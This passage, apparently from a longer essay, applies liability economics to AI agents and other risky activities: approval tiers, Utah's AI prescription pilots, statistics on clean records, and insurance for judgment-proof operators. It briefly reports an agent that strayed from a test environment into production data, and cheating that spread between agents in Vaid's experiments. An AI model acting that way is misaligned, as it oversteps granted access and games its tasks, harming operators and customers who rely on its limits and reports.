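Requiring approval takes up a reviewer's time, delays the action, and may force the agent to stop its other work. If an agent that does $20 worth of work an hour asks a question at six in the evening and waits until nine the next morning, the delay costs $300. An operator can avoid most of this loss by letting the agent continue with other tasks, but some actions lose their value quickly.

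In the earlier server example, the total benefit is $150 when the agent acts at once. Suppose that if the agent reports each disconnection, an engineer can reverse false alarms sooner, which reduces the expected harm to $60. If the engineer must approve each disconnection, they catch half of the false alarms beforehand, and the expected harm falls to $40. Either way, the engineer's time costs $5. The last two columns show the net gain to everyone if waiting for approval reduces the benefit by a tenth or a half.

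| Tier | Expected harm | Engineer's time | Net gain if waiting destroys a tenth | Net gain if waiting destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | $80 | $0 | $70 | $70 |
| Run and report | $60 | $5 | $85 | $85 |
| Ask first | $40 | $5 | $90 | $30 |
| Never | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

"Ask first" is best if waiting destroys less than $20 of the benefit. Otherwise, the agent should run and report. Doubling the benefit to $300 would not change the choice of tier unless it also increased the amount lost by waiting. The operator should include the other firms' losses in that amount, because its own losses are only a third of the total and counting them alone would lead it to ask for approval too often.

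These figures also depend on the engineer reading the requests. If the engineer approves everything without looking, the harm stays at $80. "Ask first" then gains $50 when little is lost by waiting and loses $10 when half is lost, so letting the agent run would be better in both cases.

Urgency is also easy to fake. A fraudster who wants a healthy server offline could imitate an attack, and one who wants money could claim that a payment must go out within the hour. An operator should therefore decide in advance which kinds of action are urgent enough to skip approval, instead of letting the agent judge each case by the messages it receives. Disconnecting a server is a reasonable candidate because an engineer can reconnect it. A payment to a new account is much less suitable, since the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the report.

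### The value of full autonomy

Some researchers apply the same weighing to a whole kind of system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels of AI system by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the fourth, it chooses which available functions to use and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

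They gathered claims about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They then considered how these benefits and risks change as a system becomes more autonomous. Risks to privacy, safety and security increase, but so do some benefits. For example, a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks with less guidance. They still find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

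This is consistent if systems at the lower levels already provide most of the benefits, so that the final step adds mainly risk. Comparing the final step with the lower levels is also right, because the value of an activity depends on how much worse the next best alternative would be. But Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate the size or probability of any benefit or harm, so they cannot show how much the final step adds. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and the error was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. That is a very good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to require approval before an agent disconnects a server, because a mistake there does little harm and an engineer can soon correct it.

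Ramakrishnan replies that it is too general to ask about the value of a whole technology. He argues that advanced models that diagnose illness are probably beneficial, even if fully autonomous, generally capable agents do more harm than good. His example shows that a judgment about one kind of system is a poor guide to the liability rule, or the tier, for a particular use. It is consistent with the case against full autonomy, because a diagnostic model does not need to write and run code without limits.

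The value of a capability can also depend on who has it. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan thinks releasing such a model openly might sometimes help defenders more, though he calls the balance an open empirical question. Anthropic gave one powerful model first to a limited group that included organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. This let defenders use it to find and repair flaws before a wider release.

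Judging the value of each use separately works only if the agent stays within the use that someone has judged. The PocketOS agent strayed from a test environment into production data, and the usefulness of its testing could not justify that access. The constraints that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve therefore also make Ramakrishnan's approach practical.

Their definition leaves some doubt about which constraints matter. In their table of levels, any model that creates and runs new code counts as fully autonomous, which would cover ordinary coding agents. The narrower definition refers to predefined constraints, so it could allow an agent that writes and runs code in an isolated environment it cannot leave. An operator could put that work under "run", because it is useful and any mistake stays inside the environment, and put any change to the environment's limits under "never".

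## Common activities and changes of classification over time

Under the Third Restatement, an activity in common usage is not subject to strict liability, however much risk remains after reasonable care. An activity that only one company carries out can still count as common if it is "pervasive within the community", as an electricity supplier's wires or a gas company's pipes are. Shavell lists activities that American courts have found common, including some that most people have never done, such as running a dam, irrigating crops and hauling hazardous substances.

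### Risks that people impose on one another

The best-known defence of the condition comes from the law professor George Fletcher, who argued in 1972 that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risks they impose in return. Two careful motorists impose reciprocal risks, so neither owes the other compensation for an accident. A careless motorist has to pay because he adds a risk that the other does not impose in return. Fletcher presented this as a principle of fairness and deliberately left aside its effects on useful activities.

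If nearly everyone does something, nearly everyone both imposes and bears its risks, which seems to justify an exemption for common activities. Francis Bohlen, who later led the work on the First Restatement, made a similar point in 1911 about household plumbing. A person whose home floods when a neighbour's pipe bursts has the same kind of pipes, and benefits from using them without having to pay for every accident.

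Shavell replies that common risks are often one-sided. A gas company can blow up a house, but the occupants pose no comparable danger to the company. Under Fletcher's principle, the company should be strictly liable, but the common-usage condition exempts it. The principle supports the condition only where the people who carry out an activity are also those it endangers.

Even then, strict liability may leave everyone better off. In Shavell's example, farmers burn their fields to clear underbrush, and each loses an average of $500 a year to fires that spread from other farms. Each could keep their own fires from spreading for $100 a year, perhaps by having helpers stand by, but a court could not find out afterwards whether helpers had been available. As a result, farmers spend the $100 only under strict liability, which leaves each of them $400 better off than under negligence. Because the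 example depends on a precaution that courts cannot observe, it shows that reciprocity alone is a poor reason to rule out strict liability, but not that strict liability is always better for reciprocal risks.

### One dangerous neighbour or many

Shavell's main argument against the condition starts with one person in a town who does something dangerous to the people living nearby. Suppose strict liability would make that person reduce the danger, and that doing so would be worth the cost. Then many people in the town take up the same activity, each endangering their own neighbours. The case for strict liability is as good for each of them as it was for the first person, but the condition now exempts them all.

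In symbols, let *W*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) be the combined welfare of person *i* and the people *i* endangers, under liability rule *r*ᵢ. The welfare of the whole town is

*W*₁(*r*₁) + *W*₂(*r*₂) + … + *W*ₙ(*r*ₙ).

If strict liability makes *W*₁ larger, adding more people to the sum does not change that. The argument works only if each term depends solely on one person's conduct, its victims and the liability rule. That is roughly true of people who keep venomous snakes, but not of motorists who run into each other. Shavell leaves collisions between cars out of his proposal, partly because both vehicles often suffer damage, so he and Fletcher do not really disagree about the standard example of a reciprocal risk.

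They do disagree about pedestrians and cyclists. In 2015, motor vehicles in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists. Shavell argues that if keeping a venomous snake were as dangerous to neighbours as driving is to cyclists, it would be better to exempt the few snake owners than the millions of drivers.

Posner and others have defended limiting strict liability to uncommon activities by arguing that people value common ones too highly to give them up, so strict liability would change little. Shavell sees no reason to think a poodle gives its owner more pleasure than a snake gives someone who chose to keep one. People who value driving can also skip some trips or drive more carefully. Another defence is that people guard against familiar dangers, as passers-by do when they keep away from a hedge trimmer. But if they do so successfully, little risk remains, and the activity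 is not dangerous enough for strict liability even without the requirement that it be uncommon.

Some defenders of limiting strict liability to uncommon activities worry about the cost of lawsuits. Strict liability could bring more claims, because victims don't have to prove fault, or fewer, because there would be fewer accidents and cases would settle more easily. Shavell's evidence on these costs is thin. He knows of no special concern about them in France, where strict liability dominates. But if strict liability does cost more per accident, that counts against applying it to uncommon activities too.

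### Where the condition came from

Shavell examined 163 American decisions from before 1938 and the main treatises to support the claim that the drafters of 1938 devised the condition themselves, and found none that exempted common activities regardless of their danger. Courts had imposed strict liability for some ordinary sources of harm, such as a farmer's cesspool that fouled a neighbour's well and a brewery's waste water that ran onto a city street.

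The surviving minutes of the advisers' meetings, from 1925 to 1933, do not mention the condition either. An early version appears in a draft of August 1934, which limited the category to activities with "a purpose personal to the actor". The advisers may well have discussed their reasons between 1934 and 1938, but the minutes for those years are missing from the Harvard collection that Shavell used. There is strong evidence that they did not take the condition from earlier decisions. Shavell's explanation is that they wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability narrow, but this is a conjecture. The argument about one person and many matters more than the history, because a rule can be sensible whatever its origin.

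### Cars and aircraft

American law has never classed driving as a strict liability activity, because driving has counted as common usage since the First Restatement. In France and Germany, drivers are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault. Driving is common there too, so a legal system can keep strict liability for an activity almost everyone carries out.

Aircraft did change class, from strict liability to negligence. The First Restatement treated flying, as it had developed by 1938, as ultrahazardous because even a well-maintained and well-flown aeroplane might crash onto people below. The Second Restatement kept strict liability for ground damage in a separate section. Courts gradually moved away from that rule, and by 1992 the legal scholar Jones, whom Shavell quotes, found that negligence was the norm in such lawsuits.

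Flying became both safer and more common over the same decades, and under the American test either change could justify the move to negligence, so the move can't be attributed to improved safety alone. Reciprocity does not explain it either, because people at home pose no danger to the airliners overhead.

### When agents become ordinary

If an American court put some use of AI agents in the strict liability class, that use could later leave the class by becoming common. In the earlier disclosure example, a firm whose agent sends one reviewed document a week causes expected harm of $5,200 a year. If it is the only such firm, it pays for that harm under strict liability. If a thousand firms do the same, the expected harm is $5.2 million a year, but once a court regards the practice as common usage, the customers whose records leak bear the loss, even though the agents are no more reliable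 than before. A single developer's agents might also meet the common usage test if they handled so much of a community's correspondence that a court compared the developer to the gas company.

As agents become more common, each one can also become more dangerous, because misconduct like the cheating in Vaid's experiments can pass between agents that read one another's work. Shavell's sum leaves out such effects, but here they strengthen his conclusion.

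When an operator assigns an action to a tier, the fact that everyone's agents take it without asking doesn't show that it is acceptable. An agent can book meetings without asking because a wrong booking does little harm, not because the practice is common. For payments, following common practice could lead to the wrong tier. If every firm let its agent pay invoices unchecked, each would sometimes lose money by mistake and sometimes receive it, and the losses might roughly balance. That balance may be a reason for the firms not to sue one another, but they would still be better off if each ran a check that cost less than the errors it prevented, just as the farmers were.

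Volume also matters because reviewers who face too many requests stop reading them. An operator whose reviewers are overloaded should drop some approval requirements, starting with those that prevent the least harm for the time they take. These will often be for common actions, but an operator that sorted by frequency alone could stop reviewing frequent payments while still reviewing rare, harmless actions.

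Widespread use can produce good evidence of safety, but only if someone checks the results. Without those checks, even a very large number of actions is mainly evidence that few people complained.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is running a pilot in which the tier falls as checked cases accumulate. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. Supervision has three stages:

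- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

In the terms used for office agents, the AI moves from "ask first" to "run and report" and then to something close to "run". The second stage may end at the 600th patient, since *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes it as covering 500 patients. This hardly affects the arithmetic below. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027.

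Another Utah pilot, run by Legion, also has a pass mark. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree on more than 99% before the company can move to random monthly samples. A pass mark is a better basis for lowering a tier than a patient count alone, because an AI that made many mistakes would reach its hundredth patient just as quickly.

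Both designs have critics. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected in its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous in several pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board had signed a letter of concern about an earlier prescription pilot. Whether less review is acceptable depends on how much evidence the earlier cases can provide.

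### What a clean record shows

Suppose each prescription fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves possible at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
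| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An AI that fails 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure. So even if the AI has a perfect record when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance, it could still fail often enough to cause about 12 failures among the next 400 patients.

That may be tolerable for acne creams. Suppose a bad prescription does $200 of harm, and a $5 physician's review catches every one. After 100 clean cases, the expected harm without review could still be as high as $6 a prescription, so a cautious operator keeps the review. After 500, it is at most $1.20, and the review costs more than it saves. Utah stops requiring prior approval sooner than this, but the daily check still lets a physician correct a mistake before the patient has used the cream for long.

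The same 500 cases would be far too few for the agent that sends documents outside the firm, where a mistake costs $200,000. If a review costs $10 and catches half of the mistakes, it is worth doing unless the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. To show that the rate is that low, the firm would need about 30,000 documents without a mistake. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example, the firm will almost certainly find a mistake long before it reaches that number, and should keep the review.

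The operator also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If the rate were exactly 96%, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement would be under 2%, so a clean record in Utah can only mean one without serious errors. The count should include errors in the AI's proposals that a physician corrected. Otherwise the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physician, who will soon be less involved.

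Legion's thresholds allow up to four disagreements in the first 250 requests. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a one in eight chance of passing that stage, but almost no chance of passing the next stage of 1,000 requests. The second stage is so much the better test, although the prescriptions have already gone out by then.

Occasional sampling works well for confirming that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it is slow to find a rare fault. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are faulty, the chance of finding a faulty one in a given week is about 18%, so the first discovery takes five or six weeks on average.

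### When the model changes

This arithmetic holds only if the failure rate stays the same, and a model update can change it. Like OpenAI's November 2026 models, a new version can be better in most respects and worse in one, which may be the one the old record covered. Five hundred clean cases from the old version therefore don't count toward the new version's record. New instructions, different patients or an extension to oral drugs can also change the failure rate and invalidate a record.

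The operator can sometimes run the new version on the 500 saved cases and compare the results instead of starting again with live patients. If every prescription matches one that a physician accepted, the new version also has no failures in 500, and the 0.6% bound applies again. This works only if the developer did not train the new version on those cases and the cases still resemble those of current patients. It works less well for an agent that takes many steps, because one different early choice can lead to situations that the saved cases do not contain.

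All of this requires the operator to know that the model has changed. A draft Utah law of 24 November 2026 would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the activities in the company's written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. An operator could write a similar rule for its own agents, returning an action to "ask first" after an update until the new version has passed the saved cases or built up its own record.

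## When the law restricts an activity in advance

Utah required a physician to approve the acne AI's prescriptions for the first hundred patients. It could have let the AI prescribe alone from the first day and left injured patients to sue. Whether the law restricts an activity in advance or waits for harm depends only partly on how dangerous the activity is.

### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the activity, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

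Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability to rules set in advance. A regulator that writes a safety standard has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works, and the firm that carries out the activity tends to know both better. The operator of an AI agent, for example, knows which of its own files matter, while a regulator does not. But a regulator sometimes knows more, because it can collect accident reports from hundreds of firms that have each had one accident or none. Within a firm, the value of having an agent ask a person before it acts depends on what that person knows that the agent doesn't. A bookkeeper may know that a supplier changed banks last week, so asking is worthwhile, but a reviewer who sees only what the agent sees has much less to add.

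The law has more reason to restrict an activity in advance when the firm responsible could not pay for the harm it might cause, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Almost any operator could repay $5,000 that its AI agent sent to the wrong account, but few could pay for the damage if the agent shut down a city's water supply.

Restricting an activity in advance also makes more sense when injurers are likely to escape suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or even that anyone did, as with an invisible and odourless carcinogen, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover. In an example from Shavell's 2005 survey, an accident that does $100 of harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which lowers the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and society loses $100. If victims could commit to suing, the injurer would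 spend the $1, and the expected total cost to society, including lawsuits, would be $4. Many AI agent errors are likely to escape suit for similar reasons. For example, a customer whose leaked records are used in a fraud a year later may have dealt with a dozen firms that could have leaked them. Liability works better when one victim has lost a lot and a log connects the loss to one agent.

Administrative cost tends to favour liability when harm is rare. Regulators check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts become involved only after an accident. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) treats this difference as a basic advantage of negligence. Each case is expensive, however, and several estimates put the cost of running the American liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.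 Suppose that a review costs $1 and that one agent action in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit costing $20,000 in legal fees and court time. Reviewing 100,000 actions would cost $100,000 and save at most $20,000 in litigation costs, so the reviews would also have to prevent at least $80,000 in harm to be worthwhile. The balance changes when checking is cheap. Anyone can see whether a factory's smokestack is high enough, and software can compare every payment with a spending limit for almost nothing.

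Shavell concluded that legal systems have, broadly speaking, chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment. But the determinants often conflict. If an agent's operator understands it well but could never pay for the worst harm it might cause, the first fact favors liability and the second favors regulation. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability falls short because some injurers cannot pay or are never sued, so it is generally best to use both.

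### A $5 million operator and a $200 million loss

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an operator with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, perhaps by disabling a regional payment network. The operator could spend $500,000 a year on a separate system that blocks dangerous commands and cuts that chance to 0.1%.

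The safeguard costs $500,000 and lowers society's expected harm by $1.8 million, from $2 million to $200,000. But a strictly liable operator can lose only the $5 million it has, so the safeguard lowers the operator's own expected loss by just $45,000, from $50,000 to $5,000. The operator skips the safeguard because it costs more than that.

In the notation used for activity levels, society wants the level of care that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. An operator with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises

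*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

and takes too little care. In this example it would buy the safeguard only if 0.9% of *y* came to more than $500,000, which requires assets of about $56 million. That is well short of $200 million. A firm need not be able to pay for the whole disaster to have good reason to prevent it, provided the precaution is enough of a bargain.

The calculation assumes that the operator is risk-neutral, meaning that it regards a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain (Shavell, 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). The owners of a small company may be more averse to ruin than this, but to justify this safeguard they would have to weigh the loss at about eleven times its expected value.

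Limited assets also distort the activity level. Without the safeguard, the agent costs its operator an expected $50,000 a year in liability, so the operator will run it for a profit of $60,000 even though other people can expect to lose $2 million. Higher damages would not help, because the firm already cannot pay $200 million.

An operator that is hard to sue has much the same incentive to skip the safeguard as one too poor to pay the damages. Even an operator that could pay the full $200 million would skip it if it thought its chance of being sued successfully was below about 28%.

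One remedy is to make a richer party liable as well. A large contractor that is liable for its subcontractor's accidents will insist on safety equipment, and a lender that is liable for a borrower's accidents may refuse to finance a dangerous project. A developer that was liable for its customers' accidents could likewise refuse to supply an operator that lacked the safeguard. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility of making developers liable for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist group that used AI to build a weapon would be neither able to pay nor deterred by having to. Shavell lists more litigation among the drawbacks of extending liability to a richer party. Extending it to developers would also cover more harm but not all of it, because some harms would bankrupt the developer too.

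### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can deter better than strict liability when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the careful release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the careful release might persuade a jury that it owes nothing, so it has a reason to take care.

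He also gives a more detailed example with three safety programmes, each of which lowers a 2% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer has $5 billion. The table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming it pays no damages if it meets the court's standard.

| Programme | Cost | Risk left | Total cost to everyone | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence, court requires "advanced" | Developer's cost, negligence, court requires "comprehensive" |
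|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence if courts require it, which supports Ramakrishnan. He thinks negligence also gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but the figures don't support this. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which is the best one for society, the developer would return to the basic one, because being negligent and occasionally bankrupt costs less than complying. No liability rule that relies on damages can make this developer spend $200 million, since doing nothing costs it only $100 million. A regulator could instead require the comprehensive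 programme before release.

Negligence makes even less difference to the $5 million operator. The safeguard would save it $50,000 instead of $45,000, because a careful operator would owe nothing after an accident, but it still would not buy the safeguard. Buying becomes worthwhile at about $56 million in assets under strict liability and $50 million under negligence, so negligence changes the decision only for firms between those figures. The gap between the two figures widens when more risk remains after care. If the safeguard only halved the chance of disaster, they would be $100 million under strict liability and still $50 million under negligence.

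Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because it lets a general counsel tell the chief executive that thorough testing may one day save the firm from insolvency. Strict liability removes that argument, and lawyers may then lose influence within the company to people less worried about the risk. This is plausible, though it depends on the firm expecting juries to recognize thorough testing.

### Risks that nobody looks for

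Under both rules, liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their products. Ramakrishnan considers this weakness especially serious for AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. A test that reveals a danger can help a plaintiff show that the model caused an injury. It can also show that the developer knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. The test might instead help the developer prove that it was careful, so liability also gives developers a reason to test, but the makers of toxic substances have often had good reason to prefer ignorance. Ramakrishnan thinks it equally unwise to assume that AI companies care only about themselves and that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

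Even under strict liability, developers would have reasons to avoid learning about dangers or keeping evidence of harm. Juries could still award punitive damages against a developer that had known of the danger, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more valuable to plaintiffs because they would have to prove little else. A developer can also make itself harder to sue by publishing its model for anyone to download, since victims of a cyberattack may then never establish which model the attackers used. If the developer ran the model on its own computers, its logs might show who used it for the attack. Under negligence, a court might find the more dangerous form of release careless, which gives the developer some reason to hesitate. Strict liability would remove that reason, because developers would be liable whether or not they were careless.

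An operator can face the same temptation. A firm that tests its reviewers by planting known errors may find that the reviewers miss half of them, and a customer whose records later leak will want that result as evidence. The firm's lawyer might reasonably question whether to run the test at all. A rule requiring every firm to test removes that choice. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main form of AI liability, therefore concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed, with officials or neutral experts empowered to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks.

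### Consent before or payment after

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed approached the problem from the victim's side in a 1972 article that is among the best known in law and economics. They distinguished two main ways to protect something a person owns. Under what they called a property rule, anyone who wants it must first get the owner's consent, at whatever price the owner will accept. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage it without asking and then pay a sum that a court sets. (They added a third rule, inalienability, under which the owner may not give it up even willingly, as with the right to vote.)

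The two main rules differ in who sets the price. Suppose a photo-storage company's agent could save $50 by deleting an album that looks like a duplicate. The customer would not give it up for less than $5,000, but a court cannot observe that and would award $40. If the company only has to pay afterwards, it gains $10 by deleting the album and leaves the customer $4,960 worse off. If it has to ask first, the customer refuses, and nobody has to estimate the album's value.

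Courts can easily set damages for the loss of a car, because they can look up what a similar car costs. Shavell contrasts this with the loss of a family photo album, a disabling injury and a beach ruined by oil. None of these has a market price, and the value of an album varies greatly from one person to the next, so courts are likely to get the damages wrong. If they set damages too low, injurers will take too little care.

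One reason for an agent to ask before risking irreversible harm is that the customer often can't buy a replacement for what is lost. The other is that "run and report" relies on someone undoing the mistake, and if the album is gone for good, all the customer gets is notice of the loss. A tested backup solves both problems because the album can be restored from it.

The case for having an AI agent ask for approval before acting is strongest when the action is irreversible, the loss would be large, and money would be a poor substitute for what was lost. An email can't be unsent, but most emails do no harm. A mistaken $5,000 transfer may be impossible to recall, but the victim is no worse off if the operator pays them $5,000. Actions that meet all three conditions are probably a small minority, since few of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible at all.

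It also matters whose consent the agent obtains. When an assistant asks its user before deleting the user's own files, the person who would bear the loss decides, as Calabresi and Melamed's property rule requires. But when an agent asks an employee before sending out a customer's records, the employee consents on behalf of the firm, and the customer has no say. For the customer, that approval is only a precaution the firm takes. An employee of the $5 million operator might approve a dangerous command for the same reason the firm skipped the safeguard.

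It is often impossible to get permission from everyone an activity puts at risk. A driver cannot know in advance which pedestrian the car might hit, and a polluter's victims may number in the thousands or not know that they are exposed. Regulators can give or refuse permission on their behalf, as they do when a mining company submits its blasting design. This approval is valuable largely because the regulator is independent of the company.

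### Licences, standards, insurance and bans

Prior restriction can take several forms, and most of them would let the $5 million operator go on working.

| Instrument | What the $5 million operator would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Get someone's consent for every dangerous command | Costs time on every command and depends on attention |
| Licence | Satisfy an authority once, and keep satisfying it to avoid losing the licence | The agent or its use may change after the check |
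| Safety standard | Install the $500,000 safeguard | The authority may require the wrong precaution |
| Compulsory insurance | Buy cover for $200 million | Works badly if the insurer cannot see the precautions |
| Bond | Deposit money that it forfeits if the agent does harm | Shuts out firms that cannot raise the money |
| Injunction | Obey a court order that a threatened bank has obtained | The bank must learn of the danger in time |
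| Ban | Stop running the agent | Loses the whole benefit |

Insurance looks like the simplest solution, because an insurer would calculate the expected losses, which the operator has no reason to do. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, full cover would cost $2 million a year without the safeguard and $200,000 with it, so the operator would spend $500,000 on the safeguard to save $1.8 million in premiums. The law has to make this insurance compulsory, because the operator would not buy it voluntarily. As Shavell points out, someone with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability is paying mostly to cover $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

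But if the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard is in place, it charges the same premium either way. A fully insured operator then saves nothing by installing the safeguard, whereas an uninsured one still saves $45,000. Shavell accepts that forbidding liability insurance may be better than requiring it in such cases. An insurer can probably check a software safeguard more easily than a driver's attention, but only if the operator allows access.

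Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and think that premiums tied to safety standards could reward responsible development. But they warn that the largest losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover. Many applications may also depend on the same few models and fail together, so an insurer could face claims from many clients at once. For uninsurable catastrophes, they propose wider use of punitive damages. They expect insurers to face claims over near misses as well, which have the advantage of arriving while the firm still has money to pay.

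A bond of about $56 million would give any strictly liable operator enough reason to install the safeguard, but this operator could not raise it. If the agent is useful, closing the firm for lack of a bond would be a loss. Suppose the agent earns $3 million a year before the costs of safety and accidents. With the safeguard, society gains $2.3 million a year after subtracting the $500,000 cost and the $200,000 of expected harm that remains. Closing the firm through a bond requirement or a ban would lose that gain, while a safety standard would keep it. Another option is to charge the operator each year for the expected harm, which is $2 million without the safeguard or $200,000 with it. Shavell favours such charges where injurers are poor, because a firm that could never pay for a disaster may well be able to pay for a 1% chance of one. To set the charge, however, someone has to estimate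 that probability.

An injunction, which Shavell describes as "privately-initiated regulation", suits a danger that is already apparent to a particular victim. If an operator's agent keeps overloading another firm's server, that firm knows who is responsible and can ask a court to order the operator to stop. An injunction is much less useful against a disaster that has never happened.

### Poorly informed and inattentive approvers

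Requiring permission causes delay, which can destroy much of an action's value. A regulator that knows too little will also require the wrong things. Suppose it makes every operator install the $500,000 safeguard, including those whose agents could do only $20 million of harm. For those operators, the safeguard prevents $180,000 of expected harm a year, a net loss of $320,000. The rule gains $1.3 million at each operator like the one in the example, so it does more good than harm unless the small operators outnumber the large ones by more than four to one. A better-informed regulator would exempt any agent that could do less than about $56 million of harm. It would then have to check how much harm each agent could do, and operators would have a reason to understate it.

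Even a reviewer who knows enough to judge a request may not read it carefully. Someone with an hour a day for approvals can spend a minute on each of 60 requests or six seconds on each of 600. Adding more kinds of action to "ask first" therefore makes the existing approvals worse, and an operator should require approval only as often as its reviewers can read the requests.

Approving requests without reading them can do more damage than having no approval step. Under negligence, the operator may show the court a log of ten thousand signed approvals as proof of reasonable care. Unless the court asks how long each one took, the operator escapes liability even though the approvals prevented nothing. Under strict liability, the log would not be a defense, so the operator would have a reason to find out whether the reviews work, at least if it has enough money to lose.

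### Who pays and who needs permission

Who pays for harm and who needs permission to act are separate legal questions, and the law combines the answers in every possible way. The rules therefore do not form a single scale that runs from negligence for ordinary activities, through strict liability for dangerous ones and approval for very dangerous ones, to a ban.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
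|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | Riding a bicycle | Selling a garden chair that turns out to be defective |
| Permission needed | A fireworks display in Maryland | A fireworks display in Washington |

The two fireworks companies both needed official permission. They differ only in what happens after a careful display injures someone.

A ladder that ranks agent actions by likely damages alone would put some of them in the wrong order. A wealthy retailer's purchasing agent might occasionally cancel a supplier's order by mistake and cause a $50,000 loss. The supplier knows who did it, can prove the amount and can collect it, so the agent could run freely while the retailer pays for every error. Posting a stranger's medical history online might lead to a much smaller award, or to none if the victim never traces the leak, but that action needs to be banned or require permission, however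 strict the liability rule is.

Meeting a safety standard set in advance can still affect a firm's liability if harm occurs. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm, meeting the standard should sometimes protect the firm from liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. They worry that the risk of lawsuits may deter even careful firms from useful activities. Full protection makes sense only if the standard covers nearly everything that matters, because a protected firm has no financial reason to fix a danger that the regulator missed.

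How much liability adds to a standard depends on the firm's assets. Once the law has forced the operator with $5 million to install the safeguard, strict liability for the remaining $200,000 of expected harm costs it only $5,000 a year, which gives it little reason to do more. An operator with $300 million would bear the whole $200,000 and so would have reason to look for cheap precautions the regulator had missed.

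## What is classified: the technology, the use or the single action

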